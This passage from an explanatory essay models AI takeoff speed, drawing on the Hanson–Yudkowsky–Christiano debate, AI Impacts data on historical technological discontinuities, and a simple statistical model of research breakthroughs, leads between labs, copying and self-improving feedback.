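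Part of Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the tail. He expects smooth progress in whatever people are working hard to improve. Humans have vastly better technology than chimpanzees, but evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, so he doesn't think we can infer much from the comparison about AI that developers are trying to make useful. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison still shows that a fairly small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability. He also argues that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the impact. AlphaGo, for example, added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in playing strength.

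### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in past technology. It measures each jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge added more than 500 metres to the record, which would have taken over 130 years at that rate.

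AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years' progress as a discontinuity and one of at least 100 years' progress as a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity robust if, in its subjective judgement, the new value clearly departs from any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | All discontinuities | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

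The 14 large and robust discontinuities came from ten events, because some events affected several trends. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Progress in chess programs showed no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also showed none in 2012, when AlexNet won a major competition and drew wide attention to neural networks, but there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

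These counts overstate how common jumps are because AI Impacts (2019) studied trends that seemed likely to contain them. It collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many in response to questions on Facebook and Quora. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey of 50 technologies, which found 12 with a "big" discontinuity. If a third of those met the stricter standard of large and robust, the rate would be 8%, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied.

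Even in trends chosen for their jumps, large and robust discontinuities supplied only 14% of the progress on average, which supports Hanson's view that big steps make up a small share of the total. There is also some support for Christiano's point about effort. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day, and had two discontinuities, neither large. Six trends is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that progress is smoother in the things people care about most.

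Some of the largest jumps didn't need an unusually good idea. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes were getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. The transatlantic speed record jumped because years of gradual gains in speed counted towards it only once planes had enough range. *Lumpiness* raises the same possibility for AI, so capability could jump suddenly even if the tail of insights is thin.

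Measuring jumps in years also hides the shape of the tail. Suppose that the distribution of outcomes is fixed and the total number of draws grows by 4% a year. Records then come 25 years apart on average, and each is worth 25 years of average progress. A discontinuity is the size of the jump minus the progress expected since the previous record. Both quantities are exponential with a mean of 25 years, so the discontinuity exceeds d years with probability

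½ e^(−0.04d)

About a third of records would be more than 10 years ahead of the trend and about 1% would be more than 100 years ahead. This holds for an exponential tail with a linear trend, and for a power law with an exponential trend, whatever the value of α.

The frequency of century-long jumps depends on how fast the draws accumulate. If the number of draws grows by 1% a year, 18% of records are more than a century ahead. If it doubles every year, only about 1 record in 2,000 is even ten years ahead. The smooth trend in chess programs is weak evidence for a thin tail, since fast-growing research effort would produce a smooth trend under a heavy tail too.

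In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that no argument it has seen justifies putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the very low base rate for technology in general. It considers the question open because many thoughtful people disagree.

### A hundred times as many draws

Suppose automated researchers raise the number of independent draws from 1,000 to 100,000 without changing the distribution. The table shows how the frontier and the lead would change.

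| Tail | Typical best draw | Typical lead | Best draw as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | rises by 1.2 standard deviations | falls by about a quarter | depends on where zero is |
| Exponential | 1.7 times as large | unchanged | 0.7% → 0.01% |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.3% → 0.04% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10 times | 10 times | 1.6% → 0.16% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22 times | 22 times | 3% → 0.7% |
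| Power law, α = 0.5 | 10,000 times | 10,000 times | about 63% on average, before and after |

With a thin tail, extra research moves the frontier modestly and doesn't widen the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Under a lognormal, the leader's margin grows in absolute terms but falls from 30% to 22% of the best draw. Under any power law, the difference between the logarithms of the top two draws doesn't change.

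In every row, going from 1,000 draws to 100,000 produces the same average number of steps, about 4.6 (ln 100) new records.

If progress comes only from new draws, a given increase in draws is also worth the same number of years of progress at the old rate under exponential and power-law tails. A hundredfold increase is worth about 115 years if the number of draws had been growing by 4% a year, and less than seven if it had been doubling every year. Automated research could therefore cause a sudden acceleration even with a thin tail, if the extra draws arrived quickly enough.

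A hundred copies of one AI system probably won't make a hundred independent draws, because they share the same training and may overlook the same ideas. If they count as ten independent researchers, the lead under a power law with α = 2 grows by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10.

Who has the automated researchers also matters, because even under a thin tail, a team can gain a larger lead if it alone can automate its research. Suppose that ten teams make 100 draws each, and automation raises one team's total to 10,000. That team now has a 92% chance of holding the best draw under any continuous tail. With exponential draws, its best result averages 2.4 above the best of its rivals, compared with an average winning margin of about 1.05 when all ten teams were equal.

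### Copying, compute and repeated rounds

A lead lasts only until rivals catch up, and copying can let them do so much sooner than their own research would. Suppose that capability doubles every year for reasons other than new draws. The leader then stays ahead for about nine months on average with α = 2 and almost three years with α = 0.5. If rivals can copy any discovery within three months, the averages fall to 2.5 and 2.9 months. The tail then has little effect on how long leads last, because copying ends most of them before rivals would have caught up without it.

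This may be why Hanson and Yudkowsky differ so much about suppliers and secrecy. Hanson pictures firms sharing tools and buying components from one another, while Yudkowsky thinks special hardware or private know-how can keep rivals from copying a discovery. Recent evidence favours fast copying, since competitors closed most of o1's lead within ten weeks, but they could use the model and read about its methods. They would have less to work with if a lab kept a system entirely internal. Copying also doesn't make the original jump smaller, so progress can be sudden for the world even if no single team stays ahead.

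A discovery may also need a lot of compute to produce large benefits, as the Transformer did. Those benefits then arrive gradually and go mostly to whoever can afford the hardware, who may not be the discoverer. The scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* avoids this by assuming a system that needs very little compute.

Progress usually takes many rounds of research, which tends to even out luck. Suppose two labs each add one Pareto draw to their total in every round. With α = 3, each total averages 150 after 100 rounds, and the typical gap between the labs is about 12. With α = 0.5, one draw can still exceed all the others combined, so the gap stays comparable to the totals however long the labs continue.

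The averaging is less reassuring if gains multiply. When each round multiplies a lab's capability by a Pareto factor, the logarithms of the factors add up, and the typical gap after T rounds is about √(2T) rounds of progress, whatever the value of α. After 50 rounds, one lab would typically be about ten rounds ahead. Although the gap shrinks as a fraction of total progress, the number of rounds it represents keeps growing unless the trailing lab can catch up, by copying or otherwise.

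### Small leads with large payoffs

Even a small lead in quality can be worth a great deal. Suppose the quality of AI products has an exponential tail with mean 1, and each extra unit of quality multiplies a product's earnings by 7.4. Earnings then follow a power law with α = 0.5. The best product leads the second best by only one unit on average, yet it collects about 63% of all earnings. The same products therefore have a thin tail in quality and a very heavy tail in revenue.

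How concentrated payoffs become depends partly on whether one AI system can do many different jobs. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguishes the size of innovations from the range of tasks that belong together in one system. He discusses a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from different firms. A lead in one service would then bring little power over the others. Hanson also quotes a critic, Rohin Shah, who expects a single agent to outperform such a collection at most tasks once developers can build one. Shah's reason is that training a system end to end has usually worked better than assembling it from parts.

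Hanson compares this with old predictions that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Firms do grow when their activities need close coordination, but most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. He also thinks people underestimate how much internal structure large software systems need. The comparison is reasonable but indirect, because it concerns the advantages of size in organisations run by people, which AI might change.

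### When discoveries speed up discovery

These results all assume that a discovery doesn't affect later draws. Self-improving AI, which is the core of Yudkowsky's argument, would violate that assumption.

A simple extension shows how the tail matters in this case. Let M be the frontier, K the total number of draws so far, and suppose that the number of new draws per year is proportional to M^φ. A larger φ means that better AI speeds up research more. Under a power law, M grows like K^(1/α), so new draws arrive at a rate proportional to

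K^(φ/α)

If φ is below α, K grows by a smaller percentage each year. If φ equals α, the percentage growth rate is steady. If φ is above α, growth keeps accelerating, and in the idealised model K becomes infinite within a finite time. With α = 2, growth accelerates only if doubling the frontier more than quadruples the rate of research. With α = 0.5, doubling the frontier only has to raise the rate of research by more than 41%. A heavier tail therefore makes runaway growth easier, because each extra draw is worth more.

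Under a lognormal tail, the acceleration can start and then fade. With σ = 1, the local tail index is about 3.4 near the typical best of 1,000 draws, so growth accelerates at first if φ = 4. The index passes 4 after about 12,000 draws, and from then on each improvement speeds up research too little to keep the growth rate rising. People watching the early phase couldn't easily tell whether the acceleration would continue.

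Feedback can also widen a lead that began by luck. Suppose that α = 2, φ = 2 and the leader is 1.41 times as good as the runner-up, which is the median ratio. If each team uses only its own AI for research, the leader makes twice as many draws as the runner-up and is twice as likely to find the next record, which would widen its lead again.

One reply is that research also needs experiments, and if compute for them is scarce, better ideas may raise the number of draws only slightly, which means a low φ. Christiano expects the acceleration to begin early and be visible, because weaker AI systems would already be speeding up research before any system could run it alone. Estimates for the whole economy imply an α above 10, and most plausible values of φ would fall short of that threshold, although AI research may have a different tail. Hanson argues that a sudden takeoff by one small system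 would still require innovation to be far lumpier than usual. In this model, that is true of a takeoff that starts with one huge discovery, but if φ is above α, many modest discoveries are enough.
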